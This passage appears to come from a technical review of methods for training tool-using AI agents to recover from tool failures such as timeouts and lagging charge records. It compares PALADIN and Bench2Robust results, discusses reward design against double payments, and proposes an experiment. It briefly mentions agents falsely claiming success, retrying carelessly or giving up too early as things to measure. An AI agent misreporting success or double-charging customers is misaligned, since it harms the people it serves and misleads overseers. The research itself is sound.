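Other methods do put tool failures into training. *PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) uses supervised learning, in which a model imitates examples. It cuts each recorded tool-use task off at its first failure and has GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovers, producing more than 50,000 examples. When a tool fails after deployment, the agent also looks up the most similar of at least 55 known failures and follows the recovery listed there.

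Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 22% of failures before training, 49% with training alone, and 80% with the lookup. The other three models showed the same pattern. Recoveries can take several steps, such as a retry followed by a switch to another tool, but the main test assigns one runtime error to each task and does not systematically combine faults.

Vuddanti and colleagues tested generalization on new tasks with errors missing from the lookup list. Several results for this test, including all three success measures for Llama, are the same as those in their main table, so it is unclear whether they were measured separately. GPT-5 both simulates the tools and grades the results. One metric counts false claims of success, but none counts duplicate actions.

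*Bench2Robust*, the environment that controls whether each episode requires a retry, a different tool or a stop, trains agents on compound faults from the start. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 937 customer service tasks and tested it on 402 others. During training, the prompt included recovery notes: a list of alternative tools, estimates of how often the agent recovers from each error, and rules such as retrying at least once. The table shows success rates on the test tasks, averaged over five evaluation runs.

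| Agent | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, extra tools available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, without notes | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training improved recovery without hurting performance on fault-free tasks. With the original tools, however, the notes alone helped more than twice as much as training alone. Without the notes, the gains in other domains were small: 2.7 points on airline tasks, 1.5 on a function-calling benchmark and less than one on telecom tasks. Each model had only one training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

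The test used held-out tasks, but all nine fault types occurred during training, and any pair of them could occur together. The result therefore cannot show whether training on single faults would have been enough. The closest thing to a test of new combinations kept the same fault types but raised the limits from five faults per episode to seven, and from two in a row on one tool to three. The trained agent with notes coped with the higher limits, succeeding in 41.8% of tasks, compared with 43.8% at the limits used in training.

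Advice for one fault may also make an agent worse at handling another. The notes raised the untrained model's success rate by 20 points in episodes with timeouts but lowered it by 4.6 points in episodes where a tool returned wrong facts. A rule about retrying failed calls doesn't help an agent notice that a successful call returned something false. This evidence is weak, since one episode can contain several kinds of fault and the published rates have no margins of error.

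NoisyAgent, the method in *Learning to Act under Noise*, uses the adaptive schedule described earlier. As tool noise becomes more frequent, one episode can contain several corrupted replies, but the schedule does not deliberately combine faults. A comparison in *Bench2Robust* lists NoisyAgent's faults as including timeouts, server errors, garbled replies, partial data and wrong facts, but not outdated data. An agent trained this way would therefore not practise with a list of charges that lags behind.

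| Method | Are faults combined? | Schedule | What the test held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL-DR | No, one perturbation per sample | Fixed, uniform mix | Tasks and all runtime errors |
| PALADIN | Not systematically | Fixed set of examples | Tasks and some errors |
| *Bench2Robust* | Yes, at random | Five phases, from at most two random faults to at most five | Tasks only |

None of these tests measured how agents trained on individual faults handle a combination of those faults that was left out of training. *Bench2Robust* compares ten benchmarks and training methods by nine kinds of error. The nine do not include duplicate requests or calls that take effect and then report a failure.

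### What the reward has to check

An agent can only learn to avoid a second payment if the second payment lowers its reward. The simulator should therefore keep its own record of completed actions, as Li's sandbox does, and calculate the reward from that record. For the trip-booking agent, it would check that:

- the right flight and hotel are booked, once each
- the card has exactly one charge for the trip
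- the agent's final message matches the record, including any payment whose outcome it could not determine

The check has to wait until every request has finished. If the episode ends while the first payment is still in progress, the record may show one charge then and two a minute later. The check should cover the history of charges as well as the balance. An agent that pays twice and then gets a refund leaves the balance correct, but the customer may have been short of money in the meantime.

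Counting repeated calls is a poor way to judge whether retries are safe. To discourage endless retrying, *Bench2Robust* halves the reward after three identical calls and removes it after four. This rule doesn't penalize two identical calls, which can be enough to charge a card twice, but it would give no reward for four calls with the same idempotency key, which charge the card only once. There was good reason to worry about repetition, since without a constraint that kept the model close to its starting point, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the repetition rate passed 80%.

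The size of the penalty matters too. Suppose a payment has timed out and the agent has no key and no reliable way to check. Let x be the probability that the payment went through. The reward is 1 for a single charge, u for stopping and reporting that the outcome is unknown, and −D for a double charge. Retrying has the higher expected reward if

(1 − x) − xD > u

If a double charge and an honest stop are scored as ordinary failures, the penalty for a double charge (D) and the reward for stopping (u) are both 0, and the agent should retry unless the payment certainly went through. If a successful trip earns 1, the probability that the payment went through (x) is 0.3, and u is 0.3, the agent should stop only if D is greater than 1.33. A double charge therefore has to score lower than a trip that only fails.

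If u is too high, the agent may give up too early, which *Bench2Robust* identifies as a risk. To limit this risk, the simulator could give u only in episodes where the agent has no safe way to continue. This is easier if the trainer decides in advance which episodes those are.

### Fixing the tools instead

Removing the interaction may be better than training the agent to handle it. Duplicates became rare in Li's sandbox when every unsafe action accepted an idempotency key, and this protection also works for combinations of faults that nobody thought to include in training.

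Idempotency keys prevent duplicate payments, but they don't help when a hotel list is truncated or a seat reservation expires during a long delay. Agents still need training for those faults, and for payment tools that don't accept keys.

The protection in the simulator also has to match the protection in the real tools. In *Bench2Robust*, timed-out calls never take effect, so retrying them never causes duplicates, just as with perfect protection. An agent that learns there to retry after every timeout could pay twice when a call to an unprotected tool times out. An untested remedy is to vary whether the payment tool accepts keys and state in its description whether it does. The agent could then learn to retry freely when it has a key and to be careful when it doesn't.

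### An experiment to settle the question

A direct test would be to give two agents the same amount of training, one on single faults and the other on pairs of faults, and then compare them on pairs that neither saw in training. The design below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative.

The simulator has five faults: a payment timeout after the charge, a lagging list of charges, duplicate delivery of payment requests, a hotel rate limit and a truncated hotel list. They form ten pairs. Training leaves out two of them:

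- the payment timeout with the lagging list, which should interact
- the rate limit with the truncated list, which probably doesn't

The payment tool accepts no keys, because keys would prevent most duplicates and leave little to measure. Its documentation gives the maximum lag and the maximum processing time, so an agent that waits long enough before checking can always avoid a second payment of its own. Three groups of agents start from the same model:

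| Training group | Episodes with faults | Fault-free episodes | Total faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-free | 0 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Single faults | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Paired faults | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

Each of the eight training pairs appears in 500 episodes, and the single-fault group encounters each fault as often as the paired group does. If the paired group trained on 8,000 pairs instead, it would get twice as much practice with faults as the single-fault group, and any advantage might come from the extra practice. The comparison also includes a fault-free group and the untrained model because the choice of baseline in ToolRL-DR changed what the result seemed to mean.

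The main measurement is the share of trips with more than one charge, counted from the simulator's record. The experimenter should also report completed trips and honest stops, since an agent that never retries would make no duplicate charges. To detect a drop from 20% to 10% in the share of trips with duplicates, each group needs about 200 test trips for the held-out pair. Each group also needs several training runs, because a single run could do well by luck. One ToolRL-DR run took about nine hours on two workstation GPUs, so five runs for each of three groups would take about six days on the same hardware. Tasks with many tool calls would take longer.

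The results for the payment timeout with the lagging list could point in several directions:

| Result on the held-out pair | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Single and paired training reduce duplicates equally | Practice with separate faults carries over to the pair |
| Paired training reduces them more | Practice with some combinations teaches caution that carries over to others |
| Neither reduces them, but the paired group does well on the pairs it practised | Each harmful combination needs its own practice |
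| Single-fault training increases them above the untrained model's level | The agent has learned to retry or check too early |

Repeating the experiment with a different held-out pair would show whether the result depends on this particular interaction. The experimenter could also add a group trained with ADR, modified to skip the held-out pairs. ADR's boundary tests would still include the other combinations, so comparing this group with the single-fault and paired groups would show how much that incidental practice helps.
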